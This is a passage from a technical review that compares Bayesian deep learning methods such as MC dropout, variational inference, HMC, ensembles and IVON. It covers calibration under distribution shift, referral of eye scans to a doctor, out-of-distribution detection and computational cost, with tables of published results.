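Artificial corruptions may not resemble the changes in data that occur when models are in use. Seligmann and colleagues therefore tested six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shift comes from how people gathered the data. One task is to identify animals in pictures from cameras at new locations, and another is to classify land use in satellite images from later years.

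They also report a signed version of the calibration error, which leaves out the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)$$

A negative signed error means the model is mostly overconfident, and a positive one means it is mostly underconfident. The 100 predictions used earlier to explain ECE had gaps of −0.10 in a bin of 60 and +0.05 in a bin of 40, so their signed error is −0.04, while their ECE is 0.08. The signed error equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so it does not depend on how the predictions are binned. It can be zero for a badly calibrated model whose errors cancel, so the researchers report both the signed error and the ECE.

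The table adds a regression task in which models predict the wealth of African communities from satellite images. The signed error for this task compares how often the true value falls within the model's stated intervals with how often it should. The animal score is an F1 score averaged over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. Each method's land-use figure is for the region of the world where that method did worst.

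| Method | Animals, F1 | Signed error | Land use, accuracy | Signed error | Wealth, correlation | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.28 | −0.14 | 31% | −0.53 | 0.49 | −0.38 |
| MC dropout | 0.27 | −0.14 | 31% | −0.52 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.27 | −0.05 | 21% | −0.59 | 0.47 | −0.39 |
| SWAG | 0.30 | −0.12 | 31% | −0.50 | 0.47 | −0.39 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.31 | −0.02 | 34% | −0.27 | 0.52 | −0.28 |
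| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.32 | −0.01 | 35% | −0.25 | 0.52 | −0.27 |

Dropout hardly changed either classifier. It helped somewhat with the wealth predictions, but its intervals still contained the true value 32 percentage points less often than they should. The shortfall was already 27 points on familiar data, so most of the overconfidence was there before the shift. Combining several networks made much more difference than using dropout on one.

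The two classifiers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may partly explain why dropout had a weak effect. For the animal task, the researchers tried only dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and chose between them by F1 score. A higher rate might have lowered the confidence more. The results provide little evidence about networks trained with dropout from the start.

The ranking of methods changed again on two text tasks, classifying toxic comments and predicting the star ratings of product reviews. The most accurate methods were two forms of VI, one applied only to the last layer. Ensembles gave almost no benefit, probably because every member started from the same pre-trained language model and ended up near the same solution. Dropout was the least accurate method on the toxic comments and did not beat ordinary training there at any dropout rate the researchers tried. But most forms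 of VI were far less accurate than the other methods at recognising genetic treatments in images of cells.

### Referring eye scans to a doctor

In medicine, a useful test of uncertainty estimates is whether they can be used to refer the right cases to a doctor. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, built such a test for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They warned that relying too much on the small UCI datasets could lead researchers to favor methods that do not suit large applications.

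*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended the test with a larger network and more methods. The researchers trained models on 35,126 retina photographs from the United States to predict whether each eye had at least moderate disease. They tested the models on more American scans and on 2,929 scans from India, taken with different equipment. They ranked the new scans by each model's total entropy, set aside the most uncertain share for referral to a doctor, and scored the model on the rest.

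Their accuracies before and after half of the scans are referred to the doctor show what share of the model's errors the doctor would see. Referring scans at random would catch 50% of the errors.

| Method | US accuracy | US errors referred | India accuracy | India errors referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 82% | 86.2% | 55% |
| MC dropout | 90.9% | 86% | 86.8% | 55% |
| Mean-field VI | 85.7% | 81% | 84.1% | 75% |
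| Deep ensemble of 3 | 90.3% | 86% | 87.5% | 70% |
| Ensemble of 3 dropout networks | 91.6% | 87% | 87.6% | 52% |

On American scans, dropout was the best single-network method. On Indian scans, its accuracy fell by only four points, but its uncertainty became almost useless for choosing which patients to refer. Mean-field VI was the least accurate method in the table on both sets, but it referred three-quarters of its errors on the Indian scans to the doctor. An ensemble of dropout networks did not fix the problem, although a plain ensemble did much better.

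This failure was not visible in the AUROC for distinguishing diseased from healthy eyes across all scans. Dropout's AUROC was 91.4% on American scans and 94.0% on Indian ones, so the shift seemed harmless. With the most uncertain 70% of Indian scans referred, however, its AUROC on the remaining 30% was only 65.3%. The scans with the lowest uncertainty evidently included diseased eyes that dropout had missed.

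The ranking was reversed under a second shift. Band and colleagues trained the models on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Dropout reached 100% accuracy on the remaining scans after referring about half, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more of the scans to reach the same accuracy. Mean-field VI did worse than the ordinary network and missed many severe cases while assigning them low uncertainty.

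Dropout therefore worked well on more severe disease but poorly on new equipment and patients, although the architecture and source of training images were the same. A hospital could detect this problem before relying on the model by labelling a sample of its own scans and checking that, as the model refers more of them for human review, its accuracy on the rest rises.

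## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No label is correct for an out-of-distribution input, so a classifier can at best flag it as unfamiliar. MC dropout and full posterior methods both do this using the spread or the average of several predictions. Both usually detect such inputs slightly better than an ordinary network, but simple detectors that don't average over weights have clearly outperformed them on inputs very unlike the training data.

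### From samples to an alarm

Detection takes four steps:

1. Run the input through the network several times, with a new dropout mask or a new posterior sample each time.
2. Reduce the outputs to one number, the score, which should be higher for unfamiliar inputs.
3. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Held-out familiar data are enough to set it, for example at the level that 5% of familiar inputs exceed.
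4. To compare methods, collect some unfamiliar inputs and compute the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images. Detectors that used scores based on logits or probabilities missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. If one input in a hundred were unfamiliar, such a detector would catch at most 40 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs among 10,000 and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be correct.

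The choice of score matters because some scores use the disagreement between passes and others ignore it. Suppose every pass gives a familiar but ambiguous image the probabilities (0.6, 0.4). For an unfamiliar image, half the passes give (0.99, 0.01) and half give (0.6, 0.4). The total entropy is 0.67 for the familiar image and 0.51 for the unfamiliar one, so total entropy wrongly ranks the familiar image as the more unfamiliar of the two. Top-class confidence makes the same mistake. Mutual information, the part of the entropy due to disagreement, is 0 for the familiar image and 0.14 for the unfamiliar one.

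| Score | What it measures | Uses disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| One minus top-class confidence | How far the averaged top probability is from 1 | Partly |
| Total entropy | How evenly the averaged probabilities are spread | Partly |
| Mutual information | Total entropy minus the average entropy of the passes | Yes, and nothing else |
| Pairwise divergence | Average KL divergence between pairs of passes | Yes, and nothing else |
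| Average energy | Size of the logits | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance of the network's features from the nearest class | No |

Gillis and Trappenberg treat the choice of score as separate from the choice of method, since any score computed from samples can be applied to any set of sampled predictions. They describe pairwise divergence as more sensitive to disagreement than mutual information but less stable, because a single pair can dominate the average if one pass gives a class almost no probability and the other gives it a fair share. A related score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it has an upper limit. They don't claim that either is the better detector, and they warn that total entropy alone can be a poor detector.

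### Near and far photographs

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they don't. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, images from CIFAR-100 are near because they are similar small photographs of other classes, while SVHN's cropped images of house numbers are far.

Izmailov and colleagues tested their HMC samples on both, using top-class confidence as the score. They also report results for two dedicated detectors. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters each image before reading off the confidence. The Mahalanobis detector uses the features $h(x)$ that a single network computes just before its last layer. It finds the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features around those means, then scores an image by

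$$s(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score if the variance in that direction is 4, and 16 if the variance is 0.25.

They did not test dropout. The closest match is *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a dropout rate of 0.3 and tested it on SVHN. The table gives the AUROC from both studies.

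| Method | HMC study, CIFAR-100 (near) | HMC study, SVHN (far) | WideResNet study, SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | not reported | not reported | 0.939 |
| MC dropout | not run | not run | 0.956 |
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 | not run |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 | 0.984 |

Dropout's 0.956 doesn't show that it beats HMC, because the two studies used different networks. The WideResNet used for dropout has 28 layers and over a hundred times as many weights as the ResNet-20 in the HMC study. It also uses batch normalisation, which the HMC study removed, and was about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.6% for HMC. Such differences matter a lot, since deep ensembles scored 0.960 in one study and 0.853 in the other, a gap nearly four times HMC's lead over the ensemble on SVHN.

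Comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between studies. On the WideResNet, dropout achieved about four-fifths of the ensemble's gain over ordinary confidence, with only one trained network. In the HMC study, HMC detected far images better than the ensemble did but was almost level with it on near ones. With 10,000 images from each dataset, an AUROC of about 0.855 has a standard error of roughly 0.003, so the difference of 0.004 on near images may be due to chance. If the methods ranked the same way on both networks, HMC would beat dropout on far images, but this is a guess. The WideResNet results don't include a near test.

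In the HMC study, house numbers were no easier for the ensemble to detect than CIFAR-100 photographs, and only slightly easier for HMC, although a person would find them far more obvious. The Mahalanobis detector's score rose from 0.882 on CIFAR-100 to 0.991 on house numbers, probably because it measures how unusual an image's features are, while confidence measures only how hard the image is to assign to one of ten classes. The HMC test also provides little evidence about posterior disagreement itself, because an image can have low average confidence even when all the samples agree.

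### Dropout against other approximations

Vadera and colleagues compared dropout with SWAG on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the far dataset. Dropout did better with a score based on disagreement (AUROC 0.755, against 0.732 for SWAG), while SWAG did better with total uncertainty (0.771, against 0.752 for dropout). Neither method did well, although dropout again acted only on the final layer.

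Other comparisons found similar results. In *A Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection* (2020), MacNamee, Pakrashi and Mitros found that Bayesian models beat ordinary networks only occasionally and by small margins. *Laplace Redux* (2021), which compares versions of the Laplace approximation with VI and SWAG, describes dropout as weaker than more recent methods. That may be true on average, but much of the evidence comes from a narrow kind of test. For example, *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) compared dropout with a variational method called VOGN on images of house numbers, rooms and other scenes, all very different from CIFAR-10. It did not test inputs similar to CIFAR-10, and because it used total entropy as the score, it did not test disagreement either.

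Poor calibration is another possible reason for dropout's weak results. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) started with a batch of 100 familiar images and replaced more and more of them with unfamiliar ones. They used Gaussian dropout with a rate of 0.2 and 25 passes per image. In several tests, with both near and far images, the batch's average entropy hardly rose once more than half the images were unfamiliar. After temperature scaling, the entropy kept rising, and they conclude that calibration makes detection robust.

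This is weak evidence about detection. If the replacements are random, the average should change in a straight line as the unfamiliar share grows, so a curve that flattens halfway must partly reflect which images happened to be in the batch. Rescaling also changes the size of the scores more than their order, and AUROC depends only on the order. Calibration does help a user who has to choose one threshold for several models, or who reads the entropy as a probability of error.

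### Whether the exact posterior would do better

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that a method can approximate the posterior well and still detect unfamiliar inputs badly. Bayesian detection is usually expected to work because plausible weight settings agree on familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere. In their counterexample, a model allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. A few observations are enough to rule out $h$. The posterior then contains only $g$, so there is no disagreement even on unfamiliar inputs.

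The same point applies to neural networks, which can represent far more than two functions. Bayes' rule removes functions that don't fit the data. Any disagreement far from the data comes from the functions that remain, and the prior determines which those are.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, develop the argument using Gaussian processes, because an infinitely wide network with a suitable prior becomes one and exact inference is then possible. The variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

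$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i),$$

where $k$ is the covariance function, the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the $\beta_i$ are weights that depend on the data and on $x_*$. The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is the amount by which the training data reduce it.

With the popular RBF covariance, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2l^2)$, the prior variance is the same everywhere, and the training data reduce it less at inputs farther from them. After one noise-free observation at $x=0$ with $l=1$, the variance is 0 at that point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of training data near the input, which makes it suitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

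The covariance function of a ReLU network lacks both properties. Its prior variance varies between inputs, and D'Angelo and Henning could not relate its covariance to a distance between inputs. In the extreme case of a ReLU network without constant offsets, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100, whatever the weights. If noise-free data determine the output at some input, every posterior sample therefore also gives the same output at 100 times that input.

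D'Angelo and Henning ran exact inference on two clusters of points and found that the uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network followed the data much less closely than that of the RBF process. HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar patterns, so approximate inference was not the cause. In another test, on pairs of MNIST digits, they chose the most uncertain test digit and the least uncertain picture of clothing, and the model was much more uncertain about the digit. This is weak evidence of poor detection, because any detector with an AUROC below 1 gets at least one such pair wrong.

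A prior that is good for prediction can be bad for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For data from a repeating wave, D'Angelo and Henning compared the RBF covariance with one that assumes a repeating function. The repeating prior halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014. It also gave low uncertainty far outside the training data, because the model had learned how the wave continues. That low uncertainty is correct if the wave does continue, but it no longer shows where the training data end.

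### Replies to the argument

One reply is that networks in common use already detect unfamiliar inputs reasonably well. HMC did much better than guessing on both near and far images. In the regression tests of Foong and colleagues, exact inference with a ReLU prior was less certain in the gap between two clusters, so a ReLU prior can produce useful disagreement, at least in gaps. These results are consistent with the claim of Henning and colleagues that exact inference need not flag unfamiliar inputs, but they show that the examples in that work can't be used to judge how often it fails.

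Henning and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only low-dimensional problems. Their preferred alternative may also work less well in high dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning expect RBF uncertainty to track data density less closely as the number of input dimensions grows. For example, two photographs of cats can differ in almost every pixel, so comparing images pixel by pixel would make most new cat photographs look unfamiliar.

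Another reply is to choose a better prior. Networks with cosine units have nearly the same covariance function as an RBF process, and in low-dimensional tests their uncertainty increased away from the data. Designers can also choose the weight prior so that the network imitates a given Gaussian process, but the methods for doing this enforce the match only over a region the designer specifies. Outside that region the network can behave differently from the Gaussian process, and unfamiliar inputs may well lie there. Extending the region to cover them would require describing them in advance, which is close to training on examples of them.

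Still, the argument shows that AUROC, like accuracy and calibration, is weak evidence of how close a method is to the posterior.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues go further and argue that no classifier trained only on familiar classes should be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones. A network learns the features that separate its own classes. It can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog has the features it uses to identify trucks.

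In one test, a ResNet-18 trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 was shown dogs, which resemble the cats in its training data. The Mahalanobis detector had worked very well on house numbers, but here its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped, and no score computed from those features can distinguish the two where they overlap.

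Familiar images can also have high uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits. Their uncertainty was high, and the usual scores separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Mutual information should help here because it excludes ambiguity that all the samples agree on, but it can't help with the dogs if every sample relies on the same features.

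Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty becomes worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grows. They reason that with unlimited data, the posterior would shrink to a single setting of the weights, so networks sampled from it would no longer disagree, even on unfamiliar inputs. They tested this with a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a network that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

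The experiment is convincing for last-layer methods, but the general claim is too strong. More data narrows the posterior only in directions of weight space that affect predictions on that data. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the weights on it keep their prior distribution however many images are added. Networks sampled from a posterior over all the weights can therefore still give different predictions for some unfamiliar inputs, though not necessarily the ones that matter. Dropout at a fixed rate also avoids the decline, but only because its spread hardly depends on the amount of data.

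The most direct way to improve detection is to train on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third, "unseen" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images that still belonged to the original classes.

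### Small training sets

If disagreement is most useful when data are scarce, Bayesian networks should have their clearest advantage on small training sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared mean-field VI with ordinary networks trained on 500 to 5,000 images. The study drew 500 weight samples for each prediction and did not test dropout.

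On MNIST the advantage was large. With pictures of clothing as the far dataset, the AUROC of the entropy score was:

| Training images | Ordinary network | Mean-field VI |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.524 | 0.831 |
| 1,000 | 0.680 | 0.846 |
| 5,000 | 0.793 | 0.942 |

On handwritten Japanese characters, which are more similar to digits, VI led by 0.951 to 0.840 with 5,000 images. Part of the advantage may come from better regularisation. Raina and Schmah tuned the prior for VI but trained the ordinary network only to fit the data. With 500 images, the ordinary network was 84.2% accurate, compared with 92.6% for VI. With 5,000 images, their accuracies differed by less than a percentage point, but VI was still much better at detection, so accuracy doesn't fully explain its advantage.

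The advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. These are the AUROCs with 5,000 training images:

| Network and score | CIFAR-100 (near) | SVHN (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, entropy | 0.827 | 0.908 | 0.959 |
| VI, total entropy | 0.834 | 0.911 | 0.969 |
| VI, mutual information | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.564 |
| Ordinary, largest logit | 0.828 | 0.914 | 0.953 |
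| VI, largest average logit | 0.848 | 0.930 | 0.976 |

Mutual information, the only score here that isolates disagreement between samples, performed worst on all three datasets. On textures it was close to guessing, while total entropy was nearly perfect, so almost all the useful information came from uncertainty that the samples shared. Raina and Schmah suspect that the cause was the prior, which they centred on the ImageNet weights. If the samples all stayed close to those weights, their predictions would have differed little.

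The best score on these datasets is the largest logit after averaging over the samples. It is partly sensitive to disagreement between samples. If two samples give logits (5, 0) and (0, 5), the average is (2.5, 2.5) and the score is 2.5, but if both give (5, 0), the score is 5. The score also retains the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

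### Dropout's spread inside the network

Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, use information from even earlier in the network. Each dropout pass produces a different vector of unit outputs at every layer. They run 32 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1 and record the largest distance between any two vectors from the same layer. This gives one number per layer, from values the network has already computed.

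The choice of distance turned out to be crucial. With ordinary Euclidean distance, a well-trained digit classifier showed less spread for unfamiliar letters than for digits. Unfamiliar inputs tend to activate fewer units, so their vectors are shorter and lie closer together. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

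Suppose two passes produce the vectors (10, 0) and (10, 2) for a familiar input, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for an unfamiliar one. The Euclidean distances are 2 and 1.4, so the unfamiliar input appears more certain. The cosine distances are 0.02 and 1, so by that measure it appears less certain.

A small detector, trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, combines the layers. The baseline detector receives total entropy, mutual information and top-class confidence, and the extended one also receives the spread of every layer. Both are trained on the same examples, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how well the spread would work without labelled examples. The AUROCs below are for a random forest, a detector that combines many decision trees.

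| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data in the test | Labelled examples of each kind | Baseline | With spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Japanese characters (near) | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.979 |
| Digits | Japanese characters (near) | 10 | 0.942 | 0.969 |
| Six European languages | Five other languages | 100 | 0.765 | 0.915 |
| Software files up to 2018 | Malware from a Brazilian bank | 100 | 0.724 | 0.839 |

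For the digits, the detector learned from pictures of clothing, with no Japanese characters. For the languages, it learned from Tongan alone, which gave the largest improvement in the study. The average gain across the language tests was 0.06. Gains were less reliable for malware families missing from the training data. With 25 labelled examples of each kind, adding the spread lowered the AUROC of a simpler, linear detector from 0.778 to 0.766.

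The language classifier also allows a rare comparison of near and far inputs within one task. It was trained on languages including French, Spanish and Italian. Catalan is closely related to these, while Basque is not known to be related to any other language. The hidden-layer spread was smaller for Catalan than for Basque, as it should be, but mutual information gave the two almost the same distribution of scores. The dropout passes therefore contained information about how unfamiliar a text was, but this was lost in mutual information, the usual score, which is computed from the final probabilities.

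## Cost, data size and model type: when each family is the better choice

The methods often differ by only a few percentage points in accuracy and calibration, but the computation they need differs by factors of thousands. MC dropout takes one ordinary training run, while the HMC run on CIFAR-10 used as much computation as about 120,000 such runs. Newer algorithms have narrowed this gap, and some full posterior methods now need little more computation than dropout.

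### Training, storage and prediction

Gillis and Trappenberg express the compute for training and prediction as multiples of an ordinary network's. The table adds storage. $P$ is the number of weights, $S$ the number of samples per prediction and $M$ the number of ensemble members. The last two columns give an example with 10 million weights of 4 bytes each, 30 samples, an ensemble of five, and forward passes run one after another at 2 milliseconds each.

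| Method | Training | Stored numbers | Forward passes | Example: storage | Example: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 1 run | $P$ | $S$ | 40 MB | 60 ms |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 run, then one pass over the data | $P$ plus the last layer's covariance | 1 | 41 MB | 2 ms |
| Mean-field VI | 1 run at about twice the cost | $2P$ | $S$ | 80 MB | 60 ms |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 1 long run | $SP$ | $S$ | 1.2 GB | 60 ms |
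| Deep ensemble | $M$ runs | $MP$ | $M$ | 200 MB | 10 ms |
| HMC | Thousands of runs | $SP$ | $S$ | 1.2 GB | 60 ms |

At the rate of the CIFAR-10 run, 30 HMC samples would take as much computation as 4,200 ordinary training runs, even without burn-in. Stochastic-gradient runs vary in length, and the most accurate one in Vadera and colleagues' benchmark took about nine times as long as dropout.

The Laplace figure depends on storing the covariance compactly. If the last layer connects 512 features to ten classes, it has 5,130 weights and biases, and their full covariance matrix has about 26 million entries, more than the number of parameters in the whole network. Approximating that matrix as a Kronecker product of two smaller ones reduces the storage to about 263,000 entries.

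Dropout takes less computation to train than an ensemble but more to use. In the example, an ensemble of five needs five forward passes per prediction and dropout needs 30, so the ensemble answers six times as fast. Training on one example takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so 200 epochs on 50,000 examples take the equivalent of about 30 million passes. The ensemble's four extra training runs therefore add 120 million passes, but each prediction saves 25, so the ensemble uses less computation overall after 4.8 million predictions. An advertising model will soon make that many, though a hospital classifier may never do so.

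Applying dropout only before the last layer avoids most of the extra computation at prediction time, because the earlier layers need to run only once per input. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Brosse and colleagues (2020), who found that last-layer dropout clearly improves on ordinary confidence scores but recovers only part of the benefit of using dropout throughout the network.

### How many passes dropout needs

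Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how accuracy changes with the number of passes. They used a "supervisor", a component that rejects a prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on validation data so that the supervisor would reject a chosen share of correct predictions, such as 10%, and then measured accuracy on the inputs it accepted. They tried every number of passes from 2 to 100 on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and found that about 20 passes gave nearly the same accuracy as many more.

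The variation ratio, which is the share of passes that disagree with the overall prediction, needed more passes. With 20 passes it can take only multiples of 0.05, so a user can't choose a threshold that rejects exactly the intended share of inputs.

Twenty passes are enough to decide which predictions to reject, but they give only a rough estimate of an error bar. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation estimated from $T$ passes has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$, which is 16% for 20 passes and 7% for 100. An input close to the rejection threshold may also be accepted on one run and rejected on the next.

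Weiss and Tonella also trained ten networks at each dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9. Low rates made little difference to how well the scores identified errors, and rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well. They advise against raising the rate just to get more variation between passes. This result concerns the ranking of predictions, and the width of dropout's error bars still depends on the rate.

### Variational training at about the cost of Adam

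Mean-field VI has a reputation for being hard to train. Valdenegro-Toro reports that Bayes by Backprop, the standard training method, doesn't scale to large models because the loss grows without limit. Flipout reduces the problem by giving each example in a batch its own weight noise. When Weiss and Tonella replaced the layers of a CIFAR-10 network with Flipout layers, however, accuracy fell from 82% to 69%, while dropout kept it at 82%. On traffic signs, some training runs never produced useful predictions. Using Flipout in only a few layers fixed these failures. Weiss and Tonella caution that careful tuning might have given better results.

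Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, present an optimiser called IVON that avoids much of this trouble. It learns a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight, at nearly the same training cost as Adam, a widely used optimiser. Each step draws a weight $w$ from the current Gaussian, computes the ordinary gradient $g$ there, and estimates the curvature as

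$$\hat{h} = \frac{g\,(w-m)}{\sigma^2}$$

Near $m$ the gradient is roughly $a + h(w-m)$, where $h$ is the true curvature. The constant $a$ averages out over many draws. The other term leaves $h$, because $(w-m)^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. IVON keeps a running average of these estimates and uses it to set both the step size and the width of the Gaussian:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. If $N$ is a hundred times larger and the curvature and weight decay stay the same, $\sigma$ is ten times smaller. The spread therefore shrinks with more data, as the posterior's does, whereas the spread from dropout at a fixed rate doesn't.

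Shen and colleagues compared IVON with dropout and other methods on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the AUROC for detecting house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of flowers as unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | SVHN | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.9% | 0.288 | 4.0% | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 5.3% | 0.870 | 0.882 |
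| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 3.3% | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| MC dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.8% | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 2.4% | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.8% | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 93.6% | 0.198 | 1.4% | not reported | not reported |

IVON was about 0.9 points more accurate than dropout and equally well calibrated. It was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, though both test sets are very different from CIFAR-10. The ensemble had better accuracy and NLL than both, but it took five training runs. An ensemble of five IVON models did better still, with 94.4% accuracy and an NLL of 0.179, although its ECE rose to 2.9%.

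IVON's calibration benefit comes largely from averaging predictions over sampled weights, so a user who skips the sampling to save time loses most of it. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 that used only IVON's mean weights was 74.5% accurate, with an ECE of 15.2%. Averaging over 64 samples raised accuracy only to 75.1% but cut the ECE to 2.1%.

On ImageNet, IVON reached 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of 2.2%, compared with 76.6% and 3.8% for stochastic gradient descent. An earlier version also won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior. The organisers had computed that reference on hundreds of TPUs. The winning entry combined several IVON models, so the result doesn't show that one Gaussian is enough.

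### Samplers that keep moving

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, reduce the cost of sampling with a different kind of motion. In HMC, the puck speeds up and slows down as it crosses the loss surface. In microcanonical Langevin sampling, the weights move at constant speed and the gradient only steers them:

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I-uu^\top)\Big(\tfrac{1}{d-1}\nabla\log p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dt + \eta\,dB\Big)$$

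The unit vector $u$ gives the direction of travel, $d$ is the number of weights, and $\eta$ controls the random noise $dB$. The factor $I-uu^\top$ removes any push along $u$, so only the direction changes. The sampler has no accept-or-reject step, which saves time but leaves a small bias. It limits this bias by monitoring the energy error and adjusting the step size.

The full method trains a deep ensemble and then starts one chain from each member. Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. With two gradient computations per step, the total is 120,000, compared with about 1.1 million for the No-U-Turn Sampler in the same tests. In scaling tests, the method sampled about seven to nine times as fast as the No-U-Turn Sampler, and its predictions were at least as good.

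On a bicycle-rental dataset, training the ensemble took 5.7 minutes. Microcanonical sampling added 5.4 minutes, and the No-U-Turn Sampler added 48.3. Average log-likelihood rose from 0.39 for the plain ensemble to 0.65 with microcanonical sampling. Sommer and colleagues say that training the ensemble and then running microcanonical sampling takes about twice as long as training the ensemble alone, but across their six regression datasets it took between two and five times as long.

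These networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units, and the largest network in the study had 106,190 weights. The researchers did not compare the method with dropout. Each chain also starts from a separately trained network and mostly explores its own region. The chains sample the spread around each peak that the ensemble found, but they don't reliably give each peak its correct share of the posterior.

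Every step also needs a gradient over the whole training set, which makes the sampler impractical for large datasets. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapt it to small batches. They prove that batch noise pulls the samples away from the posterior when it is stronger in some directions than in others, as it usually is. To reduce this bias, they rescale each weight by the estimated noise in its gradient. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with correlated noise, this reduced a squared-bias score from 0.50 to 0.055, compared with 0.19 for SGLD. With exact gradients the score was 0.0001, so small batches still add considerable bias.

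### Spreading the samples over several processors

*Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (Özdemir, Streit and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that gives every graphics processor the same batch of data but different weight samples, then averages the gradients. This reduces waiting time and the memory each processor needs, but not the total computation.

In one experiment, a Bayesian vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as language models, was trained on CIFAR-10. Each epoch took about as long with 16 samples on 16 processors as with one sample on one processor. With the number of samples fixed at 16, the usual method of dividing the data among processors finished each epoch faster than parallel sampling, which divides the samples among them. But parallel sampling needed fewer epochs, because each processor cropped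 and flipped its copy of the images differently, so the two methods reached the same accuracy in about the same time.

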